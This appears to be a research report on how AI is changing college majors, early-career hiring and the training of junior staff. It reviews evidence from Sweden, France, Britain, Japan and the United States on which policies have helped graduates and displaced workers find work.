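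Both studies use Clearinghouse data, so the disagreement comes mostly from definitions. Eckhardt and Goldschlag count engineering as highly exposed because AI could do or speed up many of an engineer's tasks. Goldman counts it as fairly safe because its score measures the risk that AI will replace the worker. A student who switches from computer science to engineering has therefore moved to a safer field by Goldman's measure, but is still in a highly exposed one by Eckhardt and Goldschlag's. The studies also use different comparison years, and a subject can fall sharply from its peak and still have more students than it had in 2017.

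Light (2026), in *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?*, used course schedules from 1,019 American colleges to see where students spend their time. Light scored each field by how much its coursework overlaps with what language models can do. Between 2022–23 and 2025–26, enrollment fell by about 1.5 percent more in a field whose score was one standard deviation higher. The gap has grown each year but is still small. Computer science's share of enrollment fell in 2025–26 for the first time in twenty years.

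These studies show students leaving one subject but not exposed work as a whole. Business enrollment, for example, is growing even though Goldman estimates an above-average risk for subjects that lead to consulting, finance and law. Whether this counts as adapting depends on how far the damage spreads beyond programming, which students can't know yet. In a Gallup poll that Eckhardt and Goldschlag cite, 42 percent of bachelor's students had reconsidered their subject because of AI and 16 percent had changed it. Gallup didn't ask whether they were moving toward AI or away from it.

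Students also need programs that can take them. Lichtenberg notes that nursing programs have limited places and that engineering degrees take four to five years. But a Federal Reserve (2025) note cites research by Conzelmann and colleagues, who found that programs award more degrees when employers want more people in a field, partly by hiring more non-tenure-track teachers. The effect was larger in health and engineering, where students are heading now, than in many other fields.

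Students who started college in autumn 2025, when the fall in computer science was just becoming visible, will normally graduate in 2029. The six classes of 2023 to 2028 started before then. If adjusting takes six years, the total loss from a five-point jump rises from 20 to 30, and the three worst-hit classes bear half of it instead of three quarters. But students can change subject during a degree, so some of the later classes have probably adapted in part. Stanford awarded 70 fewer computer science bachelor's degrees in 2026 than in 2025, a fall of almost 14 percent (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*).

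### Classes that graduated before AI was taught

The classes of 2022 and 2023 had no real chance to choose a subject with ChatGPT in mind. Eckhardt and Goldschlag think that many in the class of 2024 had also committed to a subject before its release, and that the class of 2025 was the first that could have taken it into account.

According to Gioino, Orr and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, graduates in the most exposed tenth of subjects became five percentage points less likely to have a job one quarter after graduating, and their initial earnings fell 13 percent. A severe recession typically lowers college graduates' annual earnings by about 9 percent at first. About half of the 13 percent fall came from lower pay within the industries that hired them, and the rest from moves into lower-paying industries such as restaurants and retail. The gaps shrink with time but remain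 substantial for the most exposed subjects.

Part of the loss may come from the size of the classes, as in Freeman's cobweb model. In *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) put the unemployment rate of recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at about 7.1 percent and attribute part of it to the large numbers who enrolled during the coding boom. Classes are now shrinking, so those who graduated at the peak of the boom may end up worse off than those who graduated just before or after.

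Classes graduating from now on might also have an advantage if colleges teach them to work with AI. Hollingsworth and Forster describe a Tulane student, Jack Zemke, who sent hundreds of applications and got almost no response. Days before he graduated, a civil engineering firm took an interest in him because he had worked on an AI search tool for a group project. The firm wanted someone to promote AI to its staff. After a year there, he moved to an AI startup. A computing graduate from 2022 or 2023 is unlikely to have done a similar project in class, and if employers prefer new graduates, she may not get a chance to catch up.

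But most teaching has changed little so far. Light also analyzed over a million syllabuses, mostly from Texas universities, and found that fewer than 1 percent mentioned AI tools before autumn 2022, compared with more than half by autumn 2025. Most of the new rules restricted what students could do with AI. Instructors cut the weight they gave to essays by about a tenth and moved some exams back into the classroom, but these changes were far smaller than those they made during the pandemic. There isn't yet a clear line between classes that graduated before AI was taught and those that graduated after.

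Learning with AI could even leave later classes worse prepared. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed eight South Korean students or recent graduates and six experienced software engineers. They concluded that beginners used to become good engineers by struggling through problems themselves, and that students now find this hard to choose because using AI has become so normal among their classmates. The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks, and the younger ones had not started work, so the account is plausible but the study doesn't show how common or severe the problem is. If the account is right, people who learned to program before ChatGPT may have a skill that later classes lack.

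### If employers stop training beginners

The example so far assumes a class that chooses the right subject can get a good start. That assumption fails if employers no longer have a reason to train anyone.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model training as an apprenticeship. The apprentice can't afford training and can't simply promise to pay later, so she works in exchange for it (Kellogg Insight, 2026). The employer spreads the training out to get more work from her. AI has two opposing effects on this bargain, which Rayo calls "a race between the two." It does much of the simple work she would have exchanged for training, but it can also make a trained person more productive.

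The outcome in their model depends on one ratio:

R = value produced by a trained person using AI ÷ value produced by AI alone

If R is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable for the employer as it was before AI. Below that, the employer has less to teach that AI can't do, so training gets shorter and may collapse.

Suppose a trained accountant using AI produces $300,000 of work a year and AI alone produces $100,000. R is 3, so accountancy firms keep training people. If AI improves until it produces $150,000 alone while the accountant's output stays the same, R falls to 2 and training is at risk. If the accountant's output also rises by half, to $450,000, R is still 3. So a more powerful AI doesn't threaten training as long as it raises experts' output by the same proportion as its own.

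Even if training is worthwhile for the profession, individual firms may not want to pay for it. Garicano's Silicon Continent post *The AI Becker problem* describes a firm that trains a graduate into an expert and then loses her to a competitor that paid nothing for the training. Firms used to accept this risk because juniors produced useful work while they learned. If AI does that work, each firm is better off leaving the training to others, and the profession can run short of experts while graduates can't find a first job.

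Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026) shows that later classes can lose even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. In his model, beginners learn by working next to an expert and eventually become as skilled as that expert, so their eventual skill depends on whom they work with.

In an invented example, two top experts have a skill of 10, and each needs four beginners for a project. All eight beginners work for them and learn from them, so two ordinary experts with a skill of 6 can't find anyone to hire. Then AI halves the number of beginners each project needs.

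| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners working with top experts | 8 | 4 |
| Beginners working with ordinary experts | 0 | 4 |
| Output this year (sum of the skill on each project) | 20 | 32 |
| Average skill of the next generation | 10 | 8 |

Everyone still has a job, and output rises because the ordinary experts can now run projects too. But the next generation is less skilled on average and will pass on less skill to the one after it. Beginners would accept lower pay to work with the top experts, but Ide assumes they have no savings and can't borrow against their future earnings. The most they can offer is to work for nothing, which isn't enough to win back the places that AI removed.

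This slows growth, so the loss increases over time. Suppose AI raises output by 5 percent immediately but lowers growth from 2 percent a year to 1.5 percent. People are better off than they would have been without AI for about ten years, and worse off every year after. Because the loss builds gradually, comparing neighboring classes would show almost no difference.

Ide also notes that if AI saves experts enough time to run more projects, they may take on more beginners in total. In the example, if each top expert could run two projects at once, they would need all eight beginners again, and the next generation would be as skilled as before. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI suggests fewer places for beginners rather than more, but he notes that nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors went.

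Evidence from employers is mixed. McKinsey reports that in a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders, a third said AI had already reduced the basic tasks from which juniors learn. But nearly three times as many expected AI to increase their entry-level hiring in 2026 as expected a decrease. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, by contrast, far more managers expected a reduction than an increase. McKinsey also cites Bank of America, which is taking on nearly 4,000 interns and campus recruits in 2026, the same as the year before, and redesigning their jobs around AI.

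Firms may also stop training for a while and then start again. Ide cites a model by Friebel and colleagues in which AI changes how many juniors firms want for each senior, causing hiring freezes and then swings as firms adjust. Classes that graduate during a freeze would then lose most, while those that graduate when firms are short of staff could do unusually well. South Korea may be an early test, because large technology companies there have largely suspended open recruitment of junior software engineers. Yu and Moon report that only 4.4 percent of job advertisements in the country's IT sector were for entry-level positions.

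### If AI soon does nearly all work

In the extreme case, AI does almost everything that people are now paid to do. Garicano and Rayo's ratio R then falls to 1, because a trained person adds nothing to what AI produces alone. Twenty years of experience would be worth no more to an employer than a new degree, so a person's graduation year would no longer affect their chances of being hired.

People disagree about how soon this might happen. Ide notes that many technologists, including Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei and OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman, foresee a transformation that could rival or surpass the Industrial Revolution. If METR's time horizon for programming tasks keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from a work week in November 2026 to a working year by the summer of 2028, about two years before students who started college in autumn 2026 graduate. For written office work, the MIT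 researchers project that AI will, at best, come fairly close to complete success by 2030.

Neither projection covers physical work or jobs in which people want to deal with a person, and even under the MIT projection AI would still make some errors for people to catch. Students choosing a subject today still have to allow for the possibility that AI will change most office jobs before they graduate.

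Scarring, as economists measure it, would disappear in this case, because all classes would lose their earnings at the same time. But earlier classes would have had more years to earn beforehand. If most paid work ended in 2035, someone who started in 2015 would have had twenty years' pay and perhaps a house and a pension, while someone who started in 2030 would have had five years' pay and possibly a student loan.

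## Which policies have got graduates into work while hiring was weak?

Subsidized jobs and tax cuts for employers have got more young people into work, but subsidized jobs seem to help people with degrees least. Britain has twice paid employers to take on unemployed young people for six months. Two years after starting, participants were about 11 percentage points more likely to have an ordinary job than similar people who didn't take part. Among degree holders in the second scheme, the gain was only 3 points.

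Governments designed most of these policies to carry people through a temporary slump. If AI permanently reduces junior hiring, the policies that rely on employers hiring again will be less useful.

### Insurance that requires a work history

Most new American graduates haven't worked long enough to claim unemployment insurance. Schwandt and von Wachter found that people who started work when unemployment was high were no more likely to receive these benefits than people who started in better years. Von Wachter notes that newcomers usually can't get job-search help or retraining either, for the same reason.

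Relaxing the rules for unemployment insurance would fix only part of the problem. The insurance replaces some of the pay people lose while out of work, but most of college graduates' losses come from earning less in the jobs they get.

Food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, don't require a work history. When unemployment rises by three points, the share of new entrants receiving food stamps initially rises by about 1.5 percentage points, from about 10 percent. Medicaid receipt rises by about an eighth. But Schwandt and von Wachter found these increases only among people who had never gone to college. Entrants with some college but no degree briefly lost private health insurance and got no extra Medicaid, so more of them went uninsured. College graduates kept their health coverage, but no public program made up for their lost pay.

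### Making young people cheaper to hire

Swedish employers pay a flat payroll tax on top of wages, normally about 31 percent. In July 2007 a new government cut it to 21.3 percent for workers aged 19 to 25, and in January 2009 to 15.5 percent for everyone up to 26. The cut covered existing jobs as well as new ones, and payroll software applied it automatically. Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019) compared workers just young enough to qualify with workers slightly too old in *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing*.

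Eligible workers' wages stayed in line with those of slightly older colleagues, so a young worker became about 12 percent cheaper to employ. The standard theory predicts instead that competition for young workers will push up their wages until employers save nothing. Young people's employment rate rose by 2 to 3 percentage points.

In an earlier version of their paper, Saez and colleagues traced most of this gain to fewer young workers leaving or losing their jobs, which is less useful to a graduate who hasn't yet found a job. Some of the money went to older staff, because firms with many young employees raised everyone's pay. But those firms also grew faster, especially if they had been short of cash.

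The cut was expensive because it also applied to people who would have had jobs anyway. In an invented example, 60 of every 100 young people work before the cut and 62.5 work after it. The government used to collect 31.4 percent of 60 people's pay and now collects 15.5 percent of 62.5 people's pay. It gives up revenue equal to about nine young workers' pay to create 2.5 jobs, or 3.7 years' pay per job each year. Income tax from the extra workers and lower benefit spending would reduce this cost.

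The gains outlasted the tax cut, which Sweden repealed in stages in 2015 and 2016. In a follow-up, *Hysteresis from Employer Subsidies* (2021), the same three economists found that people who had benefited were still more likely to have a job once they were too old to qualify. Two years after the repeal, employment at the formerly eligible ages had not fallen back. Counting these later effects more than doubles the number of jobs the cut created. The economists suggest that employers had become less reluctant to hire young people, since job advertisements discriminated against them less and stayed that way.

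This kind of subsidy can work without a recovery, because the discount lasts as long as the law does, but only if young workers are worth hiring at the lower price. In the earlier example, a firm pays a junior analyst $60 for a routine report, and could have AI draft it for $20 plus $100 whenever the draft is bad. Without a subsidy, the firm stops using juniors once AI succeeds 60 percent of the time. A 12 percent discount lowers the junior's price to about $53 and raises that threshold to 67 percent. If AI's success rate rises by nine percentage points a year, the subsidy delays the switch by about ten months.

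France tried a much narrower policy. On 4 December 2008 the government announced relief from social contributions, the French equivalent of payroll taxes, for new hires. It lasted until December 2009 and covered only firms with fewer than ten employees and jobs paying less than 1.6 times the minimum wage. *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* (Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon, 2019) compared firms just below the size limit with firms just above it and found that the credit had raised employment without raising wages, even though many economists, Le Barbanchon notes, doubt that hiring credits work in a recession, when the underlying problem is too little demand.

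In an earlier paper, *Do Hiring Credits Work in Recessions?*, they put the net cost to the government at around zero for each job created. That is possible even if most of the money goes to hires that firms would have made anyway:

net cost per extra job = credit per hire ÷ share of hires that are extra − taxes and benefits recovered

Suppose the credit costs $2,000 per hire, and one hire in five happens only because of it. Each extra job then costs $10,000. The government breaks even if the new worker would otherwise have claimed $6,000 in benefits and now pays $4,000 in tax. If the worker is an American graduate who was getting no benefits, the net cost is $6,000. The insurance gap therefore makes a hiring credit for graduates look worse in the public accounts, even if it helps them as much as it helps other workers.

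Cahuc and his co-authors attribute the French result largely to three features of the credit. Firms didn't expect it, so they hadn't delayed hiring until it arrived. It was temporary, which gave them a reason to hire sooner. It also covered jobs where the minimum wage and other rigidities kept pay from rising to absorb the subsidy. In their simulations, permanent credits for jobs with flexible pay cost far more per job created.

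Those conditions suit a recession better than a lasting fall in demand. Many graduate jobs also pay too much for the French scheme to have covered them. The Swedish results are more encouraging on this point, because that subsidy did not raise wages at any pay level.

### Paid placements

The Future Jobs Fund, which ran from October 2009 to March 2011, created about 105,000 jobs in Britain, mostly in public bodies and charities. The government paid up to £6,500 for each one. The jobs had to last at least six months, offer at least 25 hours a week at or above the minimum wage, and benefit the local community. They were mainly for people aged 18 to 24 who had been claiming unemployment benefit for some time. Ministers said the aim was to prevent scarring.

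Britain's Department for Work and Pensions evaluated the scheme in *Impacts and Costs and Benefits of the Future Jobs Fund* (2012). Its analysts used characteristics such as age, area and past benefit claims to estimate each young person's chance of joining, then compared participants with non-participants who had a similar chance.

Participants fell behind at first because people in a placement have less time and less reason to look for another job. During the first six months, they were 25 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to have an unsubsidized job. They later moved ahead, but took 89 weeks to make up the lost time, so the scheme would have looked like a failure in an evaluation that stopped after a year.

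The government announced in May 2010 that it would end the Future Jobs Fund, long before it had these results, and the prime minister called it one of the most ineffective job schemes there had been. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research, which had reviewed DWP's method, concluded in *The Future Jobs Fund* that the scheme was one of the most effective such programs in recent history. A decade later, during the pandemic, the government introduced a very similar scheme, Kickstart, this time open to private employers as well. DWP's *Kickstart Scheme* (2024) evaluated it with much the same method.

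| | Future Jobs Fund | Kickstart |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs started | 105,000 | 163,000 |
| More likely to have an unsubsidized job after two years | 11 points | 11 points |
| Extra days in unsubsidized work over two years | 12 | 16 |
| Net cost to the government per participant | £3,100 | £4,970 |
| Net benefit to society per participant | £7,750 | £430 |

The last row reflects the accounting more than the schemes. For the Future Jobs Fund, DWP counted all of participants' output as a gain to society and left out the costs of running the scheme and training them. For Kickstart, it counted only half of participants' output and subtracted administrative costs. Both totals give extra weight to money that goes to people on low incomes.

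The 11-point gain is uncertain too, because matching can't account for motivation. DWP tested how much this mattered for Kickstart by changing the comparison group. Two years on, 65 percent of participants had a job, compared with 59 percent of similar people whose advisers had put them forward for a placement they never started and 44 percent of similar people who were never put forward. The gain is therefore somewhere between 6 and 21 points, depending on which group better shows what participants would have done without Kickstart. The 6-point estimate could be too low, because some of the people who never started a placement may have turned it down after finding something better.

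Kickstart did most for people with the fewest qualifications:

- Below the level of good school-leaving exams at 16, 29 percent would have had a job anyway, and the scheme added 17 points.
- Among people with degrees, 73 percent would have had a job anyway, and it added 3 points.

A placement cost the government about £6,850. That works out at about £40,000 for each extra person in work at the two-year mark among the least qualified, and about £228,000 among degree holders. Both figures exclude benefit savings and any gains at other times. But a scheme would have to be much better at picking out the graduates who would otherwise struggle to justify that cost.

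Even the 3-point figure may not measure what matters most to graduates, because DWP counted anyone with earnings as employed, whether they worked in a café or as an accountant. Past classes were scarred mainly by lower pay and worse employers. Neither evaluation measured whether placements led to better jobs, so they can't show whether the schemes prevented scarring.

Demand for workers recovered slowly after the Future Jobs Fund and quickly after Kickstart, yet the two schemes produced gains of about the same size. The speed of the recovery therefore doesn't seem to matter much, but placements still depend on employers having ordinary jobs to offer afterwards. Kickstart jobs had to require no more than basic training, so they let participants show reliability and gain general experience, which helps less if the jobs graduates trained for have gone.

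### Jobs that would have existed anyway

Both British schemes required employers to create new jobs, but it is hard to check what an employer would have done without the money. The National Audit Office, which audits the British government, found that DWP had limited assurance that employers would not have created the Kickstart jobs anyway. DWP did relatively little checking once it had funded a job.

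The timing made the problem worse. By the time Kickstart was operating at scale, the economy was reopening, and the auditors warned, in conclusions reprinted by FE News, of a greater risk of paying for jobs that firms would have created anyway. DWP had assumed from the start that only half of what participants produced would be additional. If the true share was 30 percent, society got back 83 pence over two years for each pound spent, instead of £1.18.

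Subsidized workers can also take jobs from other people. The Treasury-style method that DWP follows assumes that 45 percent of the time spent in subsidized jobs, and 20 percent of the extra time in ordinary jobs afterwards, displaces other people's work. Applying both assumptions to the Future Jobs Fund cuts its estimated benefit to society from £7,750 to £5,350 per participant. Fishwick and colleagues (2011), in *Future Jobs Fund*, found relatively little effect on the adult job market. But in the busiest months, these placements accounted for 44 percent of the young people leaving benefits after six months or more, so other young jobseekers are more likely to have lost out.

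In a French experiment, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) measured this displacement directly among young, educated jobseekers, the people most like unlucky graduates. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* covers intensive help with finding work in 235 local areas. The researchers first randomly chose what share of jobseekers in each area would get help, from none to all, and then randomly chose the individuals. This let them compare people who got no help in areas where many others did with people in areas where nobody did.

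After eight months, those who had been offered help were more likely to have a stable job. But the gain soon faded, and part of it had come at the expense of jobseekers who got no help. Displacement was worst in weak job markets and where educated people competed mainly with each other. Help with applications can affect who gets a scarce vacancy, but it can't increase the number of vacancies. If AI leaves fewer junior jobs, coaching graduates for interviews will mostly change which members of a class lose out.

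### Programs that pay off late

*What Works?*, a 2018 review by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber, covered more than 200 studies of programs for unemployed people. The average effect on employment was close to zero in the short run and became more positive two to three years after a program ended. Programs that taught skills had larger gains, and subsidized public-sector jobs had the smallest. Gains were more common in recessions. The Future Jobs Fund was also slow to show gains, but it did unusually well for a scheme whose employers were mostly public bodies and charities.

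The typical youth employment program has done less well than Britain's placements did. Kluve and co-authors reviewed 113 evaluations worldwide in *Do Youth Employment Programs Improve Labor Market Outcomes?* (2019) and found that only a little over a third of the results showed a statistically significant gain in employment or earnings. Such gains were more common in poorer countries than in rich ones.

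Some benefits take much longer than three years to appear. Between 1933 and 1942, the Civilian Conservation Corps employed about three million young American men, mostly from poor families, to plant trees and build parks. They lived in camps and earned $30 a month, most of which went to their families. In *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program* (2024), Anna Aizer and her co-authors used census, army, Social Security and death records to track men who had served in Colorado and New Mexico.

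Aizer and her colleagues compared men who had served for longer with men who had served for less time. Longer service didn't improve employment or wages in the first few years, but the men who served longer earned more over their lifetimes and were more likely to move. They were also taller and healthier, and lived about a year longer for each extra year in the Corps. Men who left early may have differed from those who stayed, so the researchers adjusted their estimates using a randomized trial of the Job Corps, a similar modern program.

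This result supports judging youth programs over decades, but it is a poor guide to how public work would affect graduates today. Some of the gain probably came from regular meals and medical care, which many of these men had lacked. They also left the camps shortly before or during a war that created jobs for almost everyone, so the result doesn't show what public work achieves if private demand never recovers.

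### Waiting in education

Graduates can also avoid a bad market by staying in education, but von Wachter points out that postponing entry is difficult or costly for most of them. As a rough illustration, if unemployment is five points above normal in the first year of a recession and two points above normal two years later, a graduate who waits two years avoids three points of unemployment at entry. At roughly $4,700 a point, that saves about $14,000 over the next ten years. A graduate who instead took a poor job at $35,000 a year would earn $70,000 during the two years and pay no tuition.

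Staying in education to wait out a slump rarely pays off by itself, so the extra degree has to raise earnings enough to cover its cost. Evidence from past slumps is not encouraging. Kahn found that Americans who left college around the early 1980s recession ended up with slightly more education than classes that graduated in better times, but still earned less 15 years later. She didn't test how they would have done without the extra study, which may have helped some of them.

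Starting college in a slump looks better than staying in college longer during one. Alena Bičáková, Guido Matias Cortes and Jacopo Mazza compared almost 40 classes of American graduates in *Make Your Own Luck* (2021), using regional differences in unemployment. Those who started college in bad times later earned more than those who started in good times, even after accounting for the job market they graduated into. The difference did not come from abler students enrolling or from their choice of subjects. Those who started in bad times also got better grades, which suggests that they worked harder.

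Waiting depends on a recovery more than the other policies do. If junior hiring has fallen permanently, a graduate who spends two years on a master's degree will face the same weak market afterwards, and if hiring is falling a little each year, she will face a worse one. In either case, further study makes sense only as retraining for different work.

### Guarantees and traineeships since 2025

Britain is now trying paid placements for a third time. In September 2025 the government promised a job to young people who had been looking for work while on Universal Credit, the main British benefit, for 18 months. As first announced, the guarantee covered people aged 18 to 21. The state pays the full cost of six months' work at 25 hours a week, and the first placements were due in spring 2026.

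Waiting 18 months saves money, because most people who would have found work on their own have done so by then. But the help then arrives after the early period when a bad start does the most harm. Someone who graduated in June 2025 and claimed immediately couldn't qualify until December 2026, and a typical English graduate would be too old by then under the original age limit. The design makes more sense for the least qualified, who gained most from Kickstart.

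In August 2025 Singapore announced up to 800 traineeships for graduates, lasting three to six months, with companies and public agencies, beginning that October. Trainees receive S$1,800 to S$2,400 a month, about half the usual starting salary of a university graduate there. In the private-sector scheme, the government pays 70 percent of the allowance and the employer pays the rest. Paying a share gives employers a reason to offer useful work, but they don't have to keep the trainee.

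Both schemes are too recent for anyone to measure outcomes after two years. The Singaporean one better suits a new graduate because it offers relevant experience before a long gap appears on her résumé. It works best if the company wants to hire a junior employee when the traineeship ends. Otherwise, she returns to the same job market with up to six months' experience and competes with the next graduating class.

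## What has helped people whose expected jobs did not come back?

A subsidized placement can support someone until hiring recovers. When the expected job has gone for good, the best-tested help is training designed for an industry that is short of staff. In randomized trials, it raised low-wage workers' earnings by 12 to 34 percent. Help that came late has done less. Japan set out to add 300,000 regular employees among people aged 36 to 45 who had left education during a long slump, but added only 110,000.

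### Japan's late rescue

Japanese employers filled most regular jobs with people about to graduate, so the "employment ice age" classes of 1993 to 2004 had few second chances. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat's *新たな就職氷河期世代等支援プログラム（案）* (2026) lists a plan for young people in 2003 and a "second chance" plan in 2006. But the program with the 300,000 target, designed specifically for these classes, dates from 2019 and started in April 2020, 27 years after the class of 1993 left education.

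Hello Work, the public employment service, opened special desks for the group. Employers could claim subsidies for hiring its members, giving them trial jobs or making non-regular staff regular. The Japan Times (2019) described plans for private firms to run training and for workers to get licenses quickly in transport and construction, which were short of staff. It also doubted that the program would change employers' preference for people fresh out of school. Jiji Press put the budget at over ¥65 billion through fiscal 2022. That is about ¥217,000 for each extra regular employee in the target, or roughly half a month's pay for a man in his early forties.

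The pandemic then weakened hiring, and the government extended the program by two years. The figures below, from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat's *就職氷河期世代等の支援について* (2025), follow the people who were 36 to 45 in 2019.

| Position | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular employees | 9.23 million | 9.34 million |
| Company executives | 520,000 | 720,000 |
| In non-regular work for lack of a regular job | 460,000 | 350,000 |
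| Outside the labor force, and neither studying nor keeping house | 410,000 | 440,000 |

The government argues that the 200,000 extra executives should count too, because most executives were regular employees before. If all 200,000 were, about 310,000 other people must have moved into regular jobs for the number of regular employees to rise by 110,000. The arithmetic is fair, but it doesn't show that the program caused the moves.

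A comparison with people about ten years younger gives mixed evidence. The Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *就職氷河期世代の就業等の動向と支援の今後の方向性について* (2024) reports that between 2019 and 2023 the number of regular employees and executives rose by 210,000 in the ice-age group and by 110,000 in the younger group. But the number in non-regular work because they couldn't find a regular job fell by only 90,000 in the ice-age group, against 160,000 in the younger group.

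The measures varied greatly in scale. By October 2024 employers had used one subsidy to make 136,791 non-regular workers regular. Only 4,539 people had finished a trial job, although 70 percent of them moved into lasting work. Genda and colleagues described how employers can't easily tell an unlucky applicant from a weak one. Converting existing staff avoids this problem because the firm has already seen them work. For the same reason, some of these firms would probably have converted staff without the subsidy.

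Reserving vacancies for Japan's "employment ice age" generation led to few hires. According to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *就職氷河期世代等支援に関する各種事業のうち、現時点で把握している足下の実績について* (2026), employers advertised 70,483 reserved jobs and made 2,388 hires, about one for every thirty vacancies. Vacancies that welcomed this generation but were also open to others led to about one hire for every ten vacancies, though some of the people hired were from outside the group.

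Hello Work also placed 668,812 people in regular jobs between April 2020 and January 2026, six times the group's net gain to 2024. These placements cover a wider age range, and some of the people would have found a regular job anyway, so counting placements is a poor way to measure what such a program achieves.

### What the delay cost

Among Japanese men, pay had not caught up by the early forties. Those born between 1964 and 1968 earned about ¥441,000 a month at that age, in 2020 prices, while those born ten years later earned ¥402,000 and those born between 1979 and 1983 earned ¥385,000. *就職氷河期世代の実像と求められる対策* (Kondo, 2026) argues that job help in middle age can't restore the chances people lost when they were young, and that the government should stop expecting it to solve everything.

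Part of the bill hasn't arrived yet. Employees' Pension Insurance, to which employers pay half the contributions, tops up Japan's small basic pension. But in the 1990s and 2000s most non-regular workers weren't enrolled in it. Under the formula in force since 2003, each month of membership adds 0.5481 percent of average monthly pay to the yearly pension. Someone on ¥250,000 a month who spent ten years outside the scheme therefore loses:

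250,000 × 0.005481 × 120 = about ¥164,000 a year, for life

*Retirement Crisis Facing Graduates of Japan's Lost Decades* explains that retirees who can't live on the basic pension have to apply for public assistance, which taxpayers fund entirely and which is slow and costly to administer. The elderly already make up more than half of recipient households. Kondo thinks topping up low pensions in advance would cost the government less. Japan is now letting more part-time workers join a more generous pension scheme, but people in their late forties and fifties have few years left to contribute.

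In April 2026 Japan's cabinet adopted a new program to run until fiscal 2028. It keeps the job subsidies and adds help with housing, household budgets and working past 65. It has no successor to the 300,000 target. The Cabinet Secretariat's *「新たな就職氷河期世代等支援プログラム」KPI* (2026) tracks the share of the group's employees who have regular jobs, 71.2 percent in 2025, but sets no target for it. Some of the program's other targets are easy to meet. For example, the ministry aims for 70.7 percent of people who finish trial jobs to move into lasting work, slightly below the rate it had already achieved.

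### Training for an industry that is hiring

Helping people earlier works better if there are jobs to train them for. In the United States, several nonprofits run what economists call sector programs. They choose an industry that needs workers, ask employers which skills they have trouble finding, and teach those skills. They also screen applicants, teach general workplace skills, and help with problems that might make people drop out.

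*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews randomized trials of these programs, which train people for jobs in particular industries. Earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent after training, and the gains persisted. In WorkAdvance, the trial the paper examines most closely, the gains came from moving people into better-paid jobs in better-paying industries and occupations. That matters for graduates because much of the lasting loss from entering a weak job market comes from starting with the wrong employer or in the wrong kind of work.

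Four providers in Tulsa, New York City and northeast Ohio ran WorkAdvance, which enrolled 2,564 people between 2011 and 2013 and assigned them at random. MDRC's *Long-Term Effects of a Sectorial Advancement Strategy* (2020) says the program focused on jobs with a clear next step. *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation* (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2019) reports that the effects seen at two years were still present at three, and in some cases had grown. In Britain, subsidized placements took almost two years just to make up for the time participants had spent not looking for work.

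Suppose, for illustration, that training costs $8,000 and the trainee would otherwise earn $30,000 a year. A 12 percent gain is worth $3,600 a year and covers the cost in a little over two years. A 34 percent gain is worth $10,200 a year and covers it in the first year. The training could therefore be worthwhile even if AI reached the new occupation within five years, which is much harder to say of a second degree.

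Applying these results to graduates requires caution. The trials covered low-wage workers, many of whom had a lot to gain from a first decent job. A computer science graduate who retrains as a medical technician may swap one middling salary for another. Providers also screened applicants, so the results describe people they judged likely to succeed. And because the trials compared trainees with similar people who were turned away, they can't detect jobs that trainees took from somebody else. A trainee adds a worker if a hospital has vacancies it can't fill, but if there are more qualified applicants than posts, she displaces one of them, as happened with job-search help in France.

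### Retraining after a job is lost

Ordinary retraining, in which people choose a course with no employer lined up to hire them, has a more mixed record. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017), Mathematica's randomized evaluation of the main US public job program, found that access to money for training did not raise earnings over the next 30 months, but intensive help from job counselors did. The study covered adults in general as well as people who had lost jobs.

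The most encouraging evidence concerns workers who lost their jobs to imports. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program, paid for them to retrain if a government investigator approved their group's petition. Some investigators approved petitions more readily than others, and in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman used the luck of which investigator a group got to compare similar workers with and without approval. Those with approval earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, though their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade. Newly displaced workers can't get this help, because the program's authorization lapsed, so the Labor Department has not been able to approve new petitions since July 2022.

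How much people gain from going back to study depends partly on which courses they take. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed displaced workers in Washington State who went to community college. A year of study raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. For technical, mathematics and science courses, the gains were 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women. Other courses added little or nothing.

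Hyman's result suggests that retraining speeds recovery more than it permanently improves careers. A faster recovery could still be valuable to new graduates, since most wage growth happens early in a career. They also have no old occupation to abandon, and Goldman's economists attributed younger workers' smaller losses to their willingness to switch occupations.

### Paying employers to train

Sector programs train people before they are hired, whereas apprentices are paid employees from the start and split their time between the firm and a college or training center. Subsidizing an apprenticeship therefore supports training as well as a job, which is closer to what a graduate needs if AI has taken over the simple work that used to cover the cost of training juniors.

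Consider a firm that decides whether to take a trainee by weighing what she costs against what she produces:

payment needed = wages + seniors' time − value of her work − profit expected from her later

Suppose a firm pays a trainee $40,000 and spends $15,000 of senior staff time on her. Her work is worth $45,000, and the firm expects $10,000 of later profit because some trainees will stay. It breaks even without a subsidy. If AI reduces the value of her work to $30,000, the firm needs a subsidy of $15,000. If competitors also poach every trainee, it loses the later profit and needs $25,000. The subsidy makes up for the lost junior work and for the benefit other firms get from the training. But the amount needed keeps rising if AI keeps improving, and a subsidy can't rescue training in a profession where experts add little to what AI produces alone.

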